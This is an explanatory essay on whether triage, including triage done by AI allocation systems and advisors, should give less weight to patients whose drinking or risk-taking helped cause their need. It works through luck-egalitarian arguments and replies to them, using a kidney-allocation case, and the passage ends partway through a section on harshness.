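# Should AI systems weigh people's interests by how responsibly they chose?

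## The question and the distinctions it depends on

Hospitals often have too few donated organs, intensive-care beds or surgeons' hours for all the patients who need them. Deciding who gets treated first, or at all, is called triage. Most triage rules are based on how ill patients are and how much treatment would help them. Philosophers and doctors disagree about whether the rules should also take into account how a patient became ill, particularly whether the patient's own smoking, drinking or risk-taking contributed to the illness. Software now plays a part in these decisions, so the people who build it face the same question.

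Kidneys are the usual example, because the shortage is severe and long-standing. About 98,000 people in the United States were waiting for a kidney, and around 20,000 became available each year, when Lok Chan and three colleagues wrote their chapter for *Responsibility and Healthcare* (Davies, De Marco and colleagues, 2024), a collection of papers mostly by philosophers. Dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood, keeps people alive while they wait, but roughly 40 percent of patients die within five years of starting it.

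Suppose one kidney is available and two patients, A and B, could use it. They are equally ill, and a transplant would very probably succeed in either and add the same number of years. Whoever misses out will stay on dialysis and is likely to die within a year. The patients differ only in their pasts. B drank heavily for years, which helped destroy B's kidneys. A did not drink heavily, and A's kidneys failed for reasons A could not have influenced.

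The equal prognosis is artificial, but it isolates the effect of B's past choices. If heavy drinkers did worse after a transplant, a doctor could prefer A without caring about B's past. When the prognoses are equal, anyone who still prefers A must be relying on what B did. They are applying a *responsibility discount*, which means giving a person's interest less weight because that person's own choice helped cause the need or the danger. Researchers have put versions of the transplant case to members of the public and to language models.

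The usual way of adding up people's interests does not include such a discount. Economists and philosophers often compare outcomes with a social welfare function, a rule that ranks outcomes by combining everyone's well-being (how well each person's life goes for that person) into one number. The simplest version adds the amounts together. Another version gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. If A and B have had equally good lives so far and stand to gain the same amount, both versions give "A lives" and "B lives" the same score. Neither version includes the drinking, so anyone who wants it to count has to add it.

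### Four strengths of discount

People who argue about "taking responsibility into account" may have different policies in mind. A hospital could ignore conduct and choose between A and B by lot or by time on the waiting list. It could use conduct only to break ties. It could give conduct a weight that other factors can outweigh. Or it could exclude B from transplants.

An example with invented numbers shows how these policies differ. Suppose the hospital generally aims to gain as many years of life as possible, but gives B a weight of 0.75, so each year B would gain counts as three-quarters of a year. If the transplant would give A ten years and B twelve, B's twelve years count as nine, and A gets the kidney. At a milder weight of 0.9, they count as 10.8, and B gets it.

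| Policy | A and B would gain equally | A would gain 10 years, B 12 | Nobody but B needs the kidney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore conduct | Lottery or waiting time decides | B | B |
| Break ties only | A | B | B |
| Weigh conduct against other factors | A | B at 0.9, A at 0.75 | B |
| Exclude | A | A | Nobody |

In the first column, every policy except the one that ignores conduct gives the kidney to A. So if someone answers "A" in the original case, we learn very little about how large a discount they accept. They may think drinking should count only to break a tie.

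Each policy has variations. Davies and colleagues mention a weighted lottery, in which B has a smaller chance of the organ than A, as well as longer waits and cheaper, less effective treatment. The size of the need can also matter. In *From Sufficient Health to Sufficient Responsibility*, Davies and Savulescu (2020) describe Solomon, a heavy drinker who repeatedly refused his doctor's help in quitting, and Sunita, who caught hepatitis B as a child. Both now need a liver. They think Solomon's refusals weaken his claim but cannot cancel it, so Sunita comes first if only one of them can live. They think responsibility can cancel a claim only when the patient would be left in moderate need, such as back pain that still permits most daily activities.

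Patients can also be excluded before anyone compares them. The American rules for distributing kidneys are based mainly on biological features, such as age and antigen levels, and on administrative matters such as waiting time. But individual transplant programs decide who gets onto the list, partly on non-medical criteria. So even if the allocation formula ignores conduct, programs may already have excluded people who drink.

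### Responsible for what?

The claim that B is responsible is incomplete unless we specify what B is responsible for. In their chapter, Chan and colleagues distinguish three possibilities: the behaviour (drinking), the illness (kidney failure) and the refusal of treatment (not getting the kidney). An argument for the discount has to show that B's responsibility for the drinking extends to the illness and then to the refusal, and it can fail at either step.

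If B had no means of knowing that alcohol can damage the kidneys, B might be responsible for the drinking but not for the disease. Chance also affects who gets ill, since many heavy drinkers never do and many people with failed kidneys never drank. Davies and colleagues add that even "the behaviour" can mean either a single act or a habit. Smoking a cigar every day harms the lungs, but smoking one to celebrate a birth has almost no effect on them. Even if B is responsible for the disease, the refusal is still something done to B by a doctor or under a policy, and a person who finds the policy unfair will say that the policy is responsible for the refusal.

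Being "responsible" for an outcome can also mean causing it, being morally responsible for it or having to bear its consequences. *On the person in personal health responsibility* (Fystro, Hofmann and Feiring, 2022) illustrates the difference with two car crashes. Ann is driving carefully when rocks fall towards her car, and she swerves into a ravine. Bob, driving far above the speed limit, overtakes just before an almost blind curve, meets oncoming traffic and also swerves into a ravine. Both caused their crashes, but only Bob seems morally responsible for his, because he could have acted otherwise and knew, or should have known, what might happen.

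The consequences for Bob then depend on whom he is dealing with. A court fines him, takes away his licence and sends him to prison. His insurer refuses to pay for the car. The hospital treats him exactly as it treats Ann, and a third party covers the bill for both. The same finding about Bob's conduct has three different consequences, so the finding alone cannot determine what he should lose.

Philosophers distinguish attributive from substantive responsibility. Attributive responsibility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* explains, concerns whether an act is a suitable basis for judging the person. Substantive responsibility concerns what people owe one another. Someone can be responsible in the first sense without having to bear the costs of their choice. Firefighters, for example, choose a job they know is dangerous and in that sense are responsible when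 they get burned, yet a society may gladly pay for their treatment because it wants firefighters. Responsibility also doesn't always involve moral fault. A skier who breaks a leg has done nothing morally wrong, but some would still say the skier should bear part of the cost.

### Luck, and which way a reason points

Much of the case for a discount rests on a distinction that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew between two kinds of luck. *Option luck* is the outcome of a risk that the person chose and could have declined, as when a lottery ticket wins or a share price falls. *Brute luck* is good or bad fortune that does not result from such a risk, as when a genetic condition suddenly makes somebody blind. Insurance links the two. If the person who went blind could have bought insurance against blindness but chose not to, the blindness is still brute luck, but being poorer because of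 it is at least partly option luck.

The distinction between brute luck and option luck may not sort A and B cleanly. Dworkin might have classified A as brute luck and B as option luck, since he offered sick smokers as an example of people whose gamble had failed. But *Egalitarianism, option luck* reports that he also conceded the distinction may be one of degree and hard to apply to real cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a farmer who can choose between a 75 percent risk of losing the crop to cold and a 70 percent risk of losing it to floods. If the farmer takes the first and the frost comes, the farmer chose to gamble, but most of the loss looks like brute luck because the other option was almost as bad.

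The same reasoning applies to B. How much of B's kidney failure counts as option luck depends on how far abstaining would have lowered the risk, a medical question we can't answer from B's history of drinking. A tax on alcohol charges two equally heavy drinkers the same amount even if only one gets ill, whereas giving drinkers' interests less weight at the point of treatment burdens only the one who got ill.

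A reason for choosing between patients can also be *backward-looking*, based on what someone did, or *forward-looking*, based on expected results. Chan and colleagues give a violent criminal record as an example of a backward-looking reason and the number of a patient's dependents as an example of a forward-looking one, since a transplant for a parent also helps the children.

Drinking can supply either a backward-looking or a forward-looking reason, so arguments about it easily confuse the two. "B drank, so B's claim is weaker" looks back. "B will probably drink again and lose the new kidney" looks ahead, and would apply equally to a blameless patient who was just as likely to lose the organ. American guidance separates the two. *General Considerations in Assessment for Transplant Candidacy* (2021), a non-binding paper from the Ethics Committee of the OPTN, the US organ allocation network,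 allows transplant programs to consider harmful behaviour that is ongoing, untreated and likely to spoil the result. Under it, a history of such behaviour that the patient has addressed should not disqualify anyone on its own. B's current drinking could therefore count against B, but B's former drinking could count only as evidence about the future.

A responsibility discount in the strict sense is backward-looking, but it can have a forward-looking defence. A known policy of putting drinkers second might persuade other people to drink less, though whether it would is an empirical question.

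The last distinction is between endangering oneself, as B did by drinking, and endangering others, as Bob did by overtaking when he could have killed the people in the oncoming car. Many people who would never hold drinking or smoking against a patient may feel differently about a driver who is competing for a bed with the person he hit. Scarcity makes the distinction somewhat less clear, because B's illness gives A a rival for the kidney. But B did not make A ill, and B's drinking would not have affected A if there had been two kidneys.

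### Why triage is not a trial

To many people the discount sounds like punishing B with death for drinking. Chan and colleagues reply that triage and punishment have different structures. A criminal court can send a defendant to prison without having to free anyone else, whereas a doctor passes over B only because A needs the same kidney. Punishment also expresses condemnation and inflicts harm, while the doctor need not condemn B and is failing to help B in the course of helping A.

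If refusing B were a punishment, B would seem entitled to something like a trial first, and few patients could wait for one. Chan and colleagues instead suggest a general policy that presumes responsibility and lets patients argue for an exception.

Jeanette Kennett, a philosopher writing in the same collection, disagrees. Kennett defines punishment as treatment that is intentionally unwelcome, burdensome or harsh, in response to something people blame the recipient for. Refusing a patient care they would otherwise have received, on the ground that they do not deserve it, fits that definition whatever the doctor calls it.

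Which of them is right depends a good deal on how strong the discount is. Exclusion denies B a kidney even when nobody else wants it, so B's loss helps no one and is hard to distinguish from a penalty. A tie-breaker differs from punishment because one of the two patients would lose whatever the hospital did, and B's loss allows A to survive. Kennett's worry still partly applies, because a lottery would also have saved one patient, and the hospital instead decides against B because of a judgment about how B lived.

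### Where AI comes in

An AI system can face this question in at least four roles. It may be an allocation algorithm that ranks patients on a list, in which case any weight it gives to drinking applies to everyone on that list. It may advise a clinician, who can overrule it. It may be a chatbot that patients consult themselves, which is awkward because the person asking whether a drinker deserves a kidney may be B. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) notes that language models already assist with diagnosis and treatment recommendations, and that a growing number of patients consult them directly. Outside medicine, an AI system may control a self-driving car that can no longer avoid a collision and might have to choose between a pedestrian who stepped out against the light and one who waited for it. It would have a fraction of a second to choose and would know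 almost nothing about why either person was in the road.

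## The luck egalitarian argument for counting choices

The best-developed case for preferring A to B comes from luck egalitarianism, the view that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. The philosophers who built this view were debating what an egalitarian society should equalise, not transplants. They wanted to answer critics who said that equality destroys personal responsibility by guaranteeing people the same results however they behave.

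### From the desert island to the label

In *Rawls, Responsibility, and Distributive Justice*, Arneson traces the idea to John Rawls, who objected in 1971 that people's prospects depend heavily on the family and talents they were born with. Rawls wanted societies to allow inequalities only if they make the worst-off group as well off as possible. But he identified that group mainly by income and wealth, so it included both people who can barely find work and talented people who prefer leisure. Arneson thinks justice requires distinguishing between the two.

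Dworkin's theory, equality of resources (1981), counts people's choices. He imagined newcomers to a desert island who auction everything on it, each bidding with the same number of clamshells, until nobody prefers anyone else's bundle to their own. After that they live as they like, and any differences that result from their choices stand, including those from lost gambles. Knight's survey of the field, *Luck Egalitarianism* (2013), says Dworkin would tell the losers that the risk was "the fair price of the possibility of gain".

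An auction can't help someone born blind, because nobody can transfer their eyesight. Dworkin therefore proposed a hypothetical insurance market. We ask how much cover against blindness the average person would have bought if everyone had faced the same risk. The state then collects the premiums and pays that amount to blind people. But lecture notes for Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017) point out that people born blind never chose a policy, so hypothetical insurance doesn't turn their brute luck into option luck as real insurance would.

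Dworkin preferred equalising resources to equalising welfare partly because of Louis, an imaginary man who trains himself to need old claret and plovers' eggs to be as satisfied as other people. If justice required equal welfare, everyone else would have to pay for the claret. Arneson (1989) replied in *Equality and equal opportunity for welfare* that egalitarians could avoid this by equalising *opportunities* for welfare. Louis had as good a chance of a satisfying life as anyone and chose an expensive one, so nobody owes him more.

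Arneson's condition requires that people have equally good options and be equally able to use them, unless those who are less able have better options to compensate or are responsible for being less able. If B found it much harder than A to avoid heavy drinking, and B wasn't responsible for that, then A and B may never have had equal opportunities.

In the other founding paper of that year, *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, Cohen (1989) argued that Dworkin was wrong about which disadvantages call for compensation. In Cohen's example, Paul loves photography and Fred loves fishing, which is much cheaper. Dworkin sees no injustice, since Paul could afford to fish. Cohen would subsidise Paul, who can't help hating fishing, but not Louis, who chose his expensive taste. Cohen would compensate people for disadvantages that result from bad luck rather than choice, whether the disadvantage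 is a lack of money, a disability or pain.

Cohen himself uses kidney failure as an example. He contrasts people who need extra resources because they are on dialysis with people who need them because they can't be bothered to walk from an expensive grocer to a cheap market. B has kidney failure, like the first group, but B's past choices are arguably somewhat like the second group's.

Anderson (1999) introduced the name "luck egalitarians" in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, where she grouped these writers together to attack them. Dworkin later denied being one. Arneson (1999), commenting on her article, described the luck egalitarian ideal as a society in which people's prospects differ only because of voluntary choice or faulty conduct.

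### The argument in steps

The founders did not apply their principle to A and B, but it yields an argument that someone could use at the hospital:

1. It is unjust when brute luck leaves one person worse off than another.
2. It need not be unjust when a free and informed choice leaves one person worse off than another.
3. B's need for a kidney comes from a free and informed choice, and A's comes from brute luck.
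4. There is only one kidney, so one of them will end up much worse off than the other.
5. So, other things being equal, A has the stronger claim.

If B gets the kidney, A dies of an illness A could not have prevented, which is unjust by premise 1. If A gets it, B dies of an illness that B's choice helped cause, which by premise 2 may be less unjust or not unjust at all. The hospital should therefore prefer the less unjust result. Arneson's slogan for a similar principle is "fault forfeits first", meaning that if someone must have worse prospects, it is better for this to be the person whose conduct was more at fault.

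The argument compares two people, and it does not imply that B deserves to die or that a hospital should refuse to treat drinkers. Björk, Helgesson and Juth (2020), in *Better in theory than in practise?*, stress that most versions of luck egalitarianism in health care apply only under scarcity, when helping the imprudent patient would leave a prudent one worse off. If helping B would leave nobody else worse off, a luck egalitarian wants B healthy again, though someone who thinks people should get what they deserve might not. So the argument does not support excluding B when no one else needs the kidney.

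Shlomi Segall, who has written a luck egalitarian theory of health, goes further in the patient's favour. As Knight describes it, Segall objects only to inequalities that result from brute luck and never to equality. If Smith crashes through carelessness and Jones doesn't crash, doctors may restore Smith to Jones's level of health, because the two are then equal. This helps most careless patients but not B, since A and B can't both survive.

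The only way to make A and B equal is to throw the kidney away. Nobody recommends this, but someone who cared only about unchosen inequality would have no reason to save A instead. Albertsen and Knight, in *A Framework for Luck Egalitarianism in Health and Healthcare*, cite this kind of problem as a reason to combine luck egalitarianism with other values, such as extra concern for the worst off or a minimum that nobody may fall below. They report that almost all luck egalitarians accept some such combination. But once other values count too, the five steps establish only that A's claim is stronger in one respect, and not how much B would have to gain for B's claim to win.

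Restricting the argument to scarcity also protects people less than it seems to, because Björk and colleagues count costs to taxpayers and people who pay insurance premiums as well as to other patients, and almost any treatment from a shared budget costs one of these groups something. Some writers don't rely on scarcity at all. Anderson reports that under the doctrine of Eric Rakowski, the strictest of the group, an uninsured driver who caused a crash by turning illegally has no claim of justice to stay on a respirator. Cases like this led to the harshness objection, the charge that luck egalitarians abandon people whose own choices brought disaster on them.

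### Athletes, firefighters and parents

Premise 2 applies to many choices besides drinking. An amateur rugby player who breaks their neck in a match took a known risk at least as freely as B did. If B comes second, it seems the player should also come behind someone who broke their neck falling downstairs.

In *Applying Luck Egalitarianism to Health Resource Allocation*, Rahim accepts something close to this. She is wary of the theory, but suggests that if policymakers use it at all, they could give lower priority, or higher bills, to people injured in dangerous activities on holiday. Such people are less likely to be disadvantaged, and their injuries are fairly easy to trace to a choice. She would not give lower priority to smokers or people who use substances as groups. So her proposal would count against a holidaymaker injured while rock climbing before it counted against B.

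Firefighters are a harder case. Rakowski treats injuries in dangerous jobs as option luck, so a burned firefighter has no claim on public money. Anderson replies that the people firefighters protect have in effect commissioned them to run these risks, and cannot then treat the burns as the firefighters' own problem. This seems right, so premise 2 needs an exception for at least some choices that serve other people.

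Pregnancy raises a similar difficulty. Someone who plans a pregnancy usually knows that it carries medical risks. Rakowski treats the wish for children as an expensive taste that other people need not pay for. Knight's survey records the reply that women who are poor because they care for children had worse options than men, owing to a sexist division of labour, so their poverty wasn't a free choice among equals. But this reply doesn't cover the medical case. A rich woman with every advantage who bleeds heavily in childbirth also took a known risk, and it would be bizarre to give her lower priority for blood because of it.

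One way to protect her is to ask whether it would have been reasonable to expect her to choose differently. Cohen later moved in this direction. According to Knight's *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, he came to think that people are owed compensation for chosen expensive tastes that express their judgment about what is valuable, because it is unreasonable to expect people not to develop them. The same reasoning would cover parenthood and firefighting. It might also cover a drinker who sincerely believes that long evenings in the pub are part of a good life, unless someone rules that belief out.

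Expensive tastes also raise a doubt about premise 3. Cohen points out that a person can take responsibility for loving some rare kind of music and still regard its *price* as bad luck. B could similarly accept responsibility for drinking but not for the shortage of kidneys. If there were plenty, the same drinking would have led to an operation instead of probable death. A luck egalitarian can answer that the shortage is old and well known, so B could have taken it into account, but that answer works only if B also knew the medical risk. Cohen argues that choices are more or less genuine, and that the more relevant information people had, the less cause they have to complain. If so, premise 3 may be partly true of B, and the discount should shrink to match.

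### Defining imprudence without moralising

To handle the hard cases, luck egalitarians need a definition of imprudence that covers heavy drinking but not childbirth, and that isn't just a list of habits respectable people dislike. Critics have long said that no such definition exists and that the line between prudent and imprudent patients is morally arbitrary.

Björk and colleagues try to supply one. They define imprudence as a morally unacceptable consumption of common resources, meaning resources such as public health funds or pooled insurance money. An action is imprudent if and only if it meets four conditions:

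- it carries a high *risk* of using up common resources;
- the *size* of that use would be great;
- the person could easily have *avoided* it;
- the person had high *insight* into the other three.

Their example is a poor climber who tries a very difficult area out of curiosity, under no pressure, knowing that an accident is likely and that the public would pay for the treatment. A walk in the park does not meet the first condition. The first two conditions protect other people from unfair costs, and the last two ensure that the person really chose.

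This is an improvement on a list of vices, because it judges an action by how it might burden other people and not by whether it is shameful. But a firefighter could meet all four conditions. Björk and colleagues consider excusing actions done for the common good but advise against it, because officials would then have to decide which actions are good enough, and the arbitrariness would return. A planned pregnancy also comes close to meeting the conditions, since it will almost certainly use some common resources, and the parents know this and could have avoided it.

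The definition also has no cut-off points, so somebody has to decide how much risk is "high" and how much expense is "great". If they set the thresholds to cover B but not the mother, they are probably relying on a view about whether drinking is as worthwhile as having children. Björk and colleagues think their definition at least partly answers the charge of arbitrariness. They still conclude that luck egalitarianism can't be a convincing guide to health policy, and one of their reasons concerns luck itself.

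### Two drinkers with different luck

A third person, C, might have drunk exactly as B did and still have healthy kidneys. B and C chose equally responsibly, so the difference between them looks like the kind that luck egalitarians want to remove. Yet Dworkin's version allows it, and a hospital that puts B behind A disadvantages B a second time for being unluckier than C.

Thomas Christiano put an argument of this kind to Anderson, who found it compelling. He argued that when two people responsibly take the same risk and only one loses, the only difference between them is brute luck. Some writers accept the result and hold that people are owed compensation for bad option luck as well as bad brute luck, a view its critic Segall calls all-luck egalitarianism. In one version, people are due the *expected* result of their choices, the average outcome for everyone who chooses that way, whatever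 actually happens to them.

On this view, the size of the discount depends on how dangerous heavy drinking is, and B's bad luck in losing both kidneys adds nothing to it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 100 abstainers and 5 in 100 heavy drinkers lose their kidneys, and that a healthy life scores 100 and a life cut short by kidney failure scores 0. Abstaining is then worth 99 on average and heavy drinking 95, so A has fallen 99 points short of what A was due, and B 95. If the strength of a claim is proportional to the shortfall, B's claim is about 96 percent as strong as A's. That difference would break a tie, but B should get the kidney if it would give A ten years and B ten and a half. If half of all heavy drinkers lost their kidneys, B's claim would be only about half as strong as A's.

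Cohen eventually suggested that inequalities from option luck may be unfair but still legitimate, so a society might discourage gambles without forcing the winners to compensate the losers.

A tax on alcohol would treat B and C alike, but Björk and colleagues object that taxes on purchases are a crude measure of imprudence. A health official who buys cigarettes as props for an anti-smoking campaign pays the tax, and a person who never exercises pays nothing. Still, where such taxes exist, they are a reason not to give people's interests less weight at the hospital for the same conduct. Albertsen and Knight say it matters whether people have already paid for their behaviour through special taxes or higher premiums.

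### Health, health care or a whole life

So far the argument has assumed that we should look only at how A and B came to need a kidney. Albertsen and Knight show that luck egalitarians don't have to assume this. Luck egalitarians might care about access to health *care*, and so about unchosen differences in things like fees and distance from a hospital. Or they might care about *health*, in which case school meals and sewers matter too. Albertsen and Knight prefer to focus on health, because if cleaner air would improve a group's health more than another clinic would, it seems perverse to insist on the clinic.

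They then argue for looking at people's lives as a whole. If a rich patient loves his work and a poor patient has a miserable job but slightly better health, anyone who considers health alone will give priority to the rich patient and so remove the poor patient's only advantage. A luck egalitarian who considers everything would not give the rich patient priority.

This could reverse the verdict on A and B. If B grew up in poverty and A has had an easy life, that unchosen inequality may strengthen B's claim by more than B's drinking weakens it. A hospital can't realistically investigate this, and few people would want it to. A discount for drinking would therefore count one chosen disadvantage and ignore all the unchosen ones, which is hard to justify on luck egalitarian grounds.

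Albertsen and Knight accept that under scarcity, people responsible for their need should get lower priority, all else being equal. They also think that a theory sensitive to choice may sometimes work best through rules that ignore choice. One reason is that investigating patients could also hurt those who are blameless. Another is that illness falls mainly on the poor, so making people pay for their own treatment could increase unchosen inequality. Their principle also doesn't imply that people with alcohol-related disease are responsible for it. That depends on medical facts and on a theory of responsibility, which luck egalitarianism does not include.

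### Need and equal standing

Other egalitarians reject the idea that responsibility for an illness affects the claim to treatment. Norman Daniels, a philosopher of health care, bases claims to treatment on what people need in order to function normally and have a fair range of opportunities. A and B need the kidney equally, so on a view of this kind their claims are equal, and the hospital should use a lottery or waiting time. Albertsen and Knight ask why scarcity should make responsibility irrelevant if responsibility matters elsewhere. This is a fair challenge to people who would charge drinkers more but refuse to rank them lower, though it doesn't apply to anyone who thinks the cause of an illness never affects the claim to treatment.

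Daniels also objects that luck egalitarians have no reason to prefer healthy choices to unhealthy ones, as long as nobody else pays for them. Albertsen and Knight concede that luck egalitarians need a second principle, such as concern for the badly off, as a reason to help people stay healthy even if their illness would be their own fault.

Anderson thinks egalitarians should aim to end oppression and let people live together as equals, not to correct for luck. On this view, which she calls democratic equality, citizens owe one another lifelong access to whatever they need to live as equals, including food, shelter, education and medical care. People keep this guarantee even if they choose badly. For goods outside it, they bear the consequences of their own choices, so she keeps something like premise 2 for Louis's claret but rejects it for medical treatment.

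It isn't clear that equal standing can justify all medical care. The notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160* discuss terminally ill people, who may be unable to live as social equals even with treatment, and suggest that we have humanitarian reasons to care for them, unrelated to equality. A guarantee of treatment also can't settle who gets a single kidney. In a reply to her critics, Anderson (1999) says that organs should go wherever they will add the most years of life, even if that means giving a liver to an alcoholic ahead of a blameless patient with hepatitis. She asks who would deserve a heart more, a smoker or someone who ate fatty food and never exercised, and doesn't think the state should answer that question. A and B would gain the same number of years, so her rule leaves them tied.

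Anderson does let conduct count in one kind of case. Arneson had asked her whether rescuers in a national park who could not save everyone should save children, drunks or reckless climbers. She puts the children first and thinks it reasonable to favour people who kept to the rules over people who abused them, though if there are enough rescuers, everyone must be saved and the fines can come later. Drinking at home breaks no rule, but a transplant programme could require patients on its list to stop drinking, and even Anderson might then put a patient who carried on second. B did the damage before joining any list, so B would not have broken that rule.

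## How large a loss a bad choice can justify

If B's drinking weakens B's claim to the kidney, we still need to know how much B may lose because of it. Critics have raised this question most forcefully with cases in which a small mistake leads to somebody's death.

### The uninsured driver

The standard case is Anderson's uninsured driver. He makes an illegal turn and causes a crash. Witnesses tell the police that he was at fault, and the police tell the ambulance crew. When the crew find that he is also uninsured, they leave him to die. Under Rakowski's doctrine, the crew have done nothing unjust.

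Anderson accepts that ambulance crews shouldn't judge fault in an emergency, but she doesn't think this helps Rakowski. She imagines that the crew rescue the driver and a court later finds him at fault while he is still on a respirator. Switching off the machine would still be wrong, even though nobody is guessing about fault any more. The doctrine would also abandon people who weren't reckless, such as someone who, after a run of bad luck, has to drop an insurance policy to buy food for their family. That choice is sensible and perhaps even a duty.

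The case refutes little more than the claim that justice *never* requires anyone to help people whose trouble comes from option luck. The crew are already at the roadside and no one else needs their help, so the case can't show that fault is irrelevant when two people need the same thing. It also doesn't show that the driver should escape every consequence, since he could fairly lose his licence or have to pay for the other car. B differs from the driver because saving B means letting A die.

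### Replies that save the driver

Brouwer and Kloeg (2025), in an encyclopedia entry on luck egalitarianism, report that some of its defenders deny that abandoning such people is unfair. That is hard to believe in the driver's case. Most defenders instead add another value or revise the theory, which gives them several ways to justify saving him but much less support for helping B.

Segall adds a separate duty to meet everyone's basic needs, however those needs arose, so the crew must treat the driver. Park and Davies (2023), in *Rationing, Responsibility, and Vaccination during COVID-19*, note that equality may not require compensation for bad option luck, but that beneficence, charity or solidarity still might. The driver could surely complain if the crew drove past, but not if helping him were only charity. A duty to meet basic needs explains his complaint if it gives him a right to help.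 But A and B both have a basic need for the kidney, and the hospital can't meet both needs. The duty therefore supports them equally, and luck egalitarianism can still break the tie against B.

Most luck egalitarians who write about health care apply the discount only when resources are scarce, which also saves the driver. Voorhoeve argues in *Equal Opportunity, Equality, and Responsibility* that people's claims to equal shares apply only where giving one person more leaves somebody else with less, which may justify this restriction. If the crew have nobody else to treat, saving the driver takes nothing from another patient. But kidneys are almost always scarce, so the restriction rarely helps B.

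A luck egalitarian could also weigh justice against other values. Perhaps the driver's fault gives us some reason not to spend public money on him, but the value of his life gives us a much stronger reason to save him. When A and B would gain equally from the transplant, however, the other values favor neither of them, so even a tiny weight on responsibility means that A gets the kidney.

A sufficiency threshold offers B more protection. In what Davies and Savulescu call the standard version, responsibility may affect a patient's care only if this does not push or keep them below a threshold of sufficient health. The threshold might require freedom from severe pain and the ability to form and pursue plans. The driver would fall below it if the crew left him, so they must treat him. B would also fall below it without a kidney, so the hospital would have to ignore B's drinking and decide by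 lottery or waiting time.

Davies and Savulescu reject this version for choices like the one between A and B. A would fall below the threshold too, so concern about the threshold can't explain why the hospital should ignore B's fault. This is why they put Sunita, who has hepatitis B, ahead of Solomon, the heavy drinker. They add that the degree of need still matters. If Sunita had a 5 percent chance of dying in the next month without treatment, and Solomon had a 90 percent chance of dying without immediate treatment, it could be right to treat Solomon first, because his claim was much stronger before fault was considered. We therefore can't use their threshold for when fault can cancel a claim to work out how much fault weakens one.

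The remaining option is to make insurance compulsory. Luck egalitarians usually justify this by saying that people need protection from their own bad choices. Anderson objects that this amounts to telling citizens they are too stupid to run their lives. She thinks citizens owe one another medical care, and would owe it to the uninsured driver even if he had given everyone permission to leave him at the roadside. Compulsory insurance can pay for surgeons and dialysis, but it can't provide a second kidney when only one is available.

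So the driver's case is a poor guide to B's. All these replies imply that the driver should be saved, but only the standard threshold stops a hospital from giving A priority over B when both would benefit equally.

### What makes a policy harsh

In a chapter of the collection edited by Davies and colleagues, Gabriel De Marco understands a harsh response as a disproportionate one, more severe than the person's conduct warrants. Harshness can't just mean that a responsible patient does worse, because any policy that takes responsibility into account will make somebody do worse.

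A policy can be severe in at least three ways. It can reduce a claim by a large amount, even to nothing. It can reduce many claims, so that B loses priority for a kidney and also for treatment of a bone broken in an accident B didn't cause. And it can apply in many situations, not just when patients are otherwise tied. The four policies in the first section differ mainly in how much they reduce B's claim and when, but a hospital would also have to decide which of B's claims to reduce.

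A policy can be too harsh without abandoning anyone. De Marco describes a motorcyclist without a helmet who causes an accident that injures his head and breaks a pedestrian's little finger. The paramedic has time to treat both. If a rule made her treat the finger first, the motorcyclist would still have some claim to care and she would eventually treat him, but the rule would reduce his claim far too much.

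De Marco admits that our intuitions become less clear when the injuries are closer in seriousness. These intuitions are also little help with A and B, whose needs are the same. To call B's loss disproportionate, we need some idea of what a proportionate loss would be.

### Who sets the price of a choice

The fact that someone made a choice isn't enough to determine how much they should lose by it. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti argues in *Responsibility and the Consequences of Choice* (2009) that any theory of justice therefore needs a *principle of stakes*, which specifies the losses that may be attached to a given choice. Elford's *When Is Inequality Fair?* (2018) explains why the luck egalitarian principle can't fill this role. Under that principle, a person can fairly be worse off than others only if this is suitably connected to their own choices. The principle makes a choice necessary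 for a fair loss but doesn't determine how large the loss may be.

Take someone who smokes a pack of cigarettes a day for twenty years, or about 7,300 packs. The following prices are invented:

- A government taxes each pack at $2, which costs the smoker about $14,600.
- An insurer adds $50 a month to the smoker's premium, or $12,000 in all.
- A hospital puts the smoker six months further back in the queue for new lungs.
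- A hospital refuses the transplant, and the smoker dies.

The smoker has chosen to smoke the same cigarettes in every case. Smoking damages lungs whatever the rules are, but legislators, insurers and hospitals decide what other losses smokers face. They can't justify a particular loss just by pointing to the choice, because they could use the same choice to justify any of the others equally well.

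Anderson would allow a tax on each pack of cigarettes, set to cover the extra cost of treating smokers. But she rejects the economist John Roemer's scheme, which would reduce the public subsidy for a patient's treatment according to how responsible the patient was for the illness. Smokers who pay the tax are still guaranteed medical care for life, whereas a reduced subsidy could leave them too ill to live as equals.

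Brouwer and Kloeg compare several principles of stakes, using the example of Agnes, who gets hurt while rescuing a neighbour from a burning house. *Contextualism* holds that people should bear whatever consequences their choices have in the circumstances they live in. If Agnes has no health insurance, she must pay her medical bills, however large. A principle based on desert would probably require reimbursing her, because the rescue was praiseworthy. So would a principle that assigns choices whatever consequences are best for society, since society has good reason to want people to save their neighbours.

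Contextualism is the principle behind Rakowski's verdict on the driver, but it can't help a hospital write its rules. What follows from B's drinking depends partly on the rule the hospital adopts, so the hospital can't use what follows to choose the rule. Desert gives some guidance. It is hard to believe that anyone deserves to die for drinking at home, so desert seems to rule out refusing B a kidney that nobody else needs. But A doesn't deserve to die either, and desert might still favour A slightly if one of them must die.

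A principle based on what is best for society would make B's priority depend on whether putting drinkers second does any good, for instance by discouraging drinking. Elford points out that a reason can justify an inequality without making it fair. An unequal economy might make everybody richer, which could justify the inequality even if it remained unfair to the people with less. Similarly, a hospital that put B second to influence other drinkers might have a good reason, but that would not show that the result was fair to B.

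Olsaretti also argues that choosing a milder principle of stakes is part of working out what responsibility demands, rather than an outside limit on it. On the usual account, responsibility alone would permit leaving the driver to die, and we save him out of compassion or for the sake of some other value. On hers, we have no reason to think that responsibility ever required his death. He may owe a fine and the cost of the other car for his wrong turn, but the crew who treat him are not excusing him from anything he owes. This seems a better answer than charity, because it explains why he would be entitled to complain if they drove away.

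### When the loss can't be divided

A government can set a fine or a tax at almost any level, but a hospital can't divide a kidney between two patients. De Marco therefore separates two kinds of harshness that usually go together. A policy can reduce a person's claim too much, or it can lead to treatment that is too severe. Suppose Blair, a lifelong smoker, and Ingrid, who is blameless, both need new lungs, and only one pair is available. Even if the policy reduces Blair's claim by exactly the right amount, Ingrid gets the lungs and Blair gets none. Segall worries that under such a rule a little recklessness can bring "what amounts to a death sentence".

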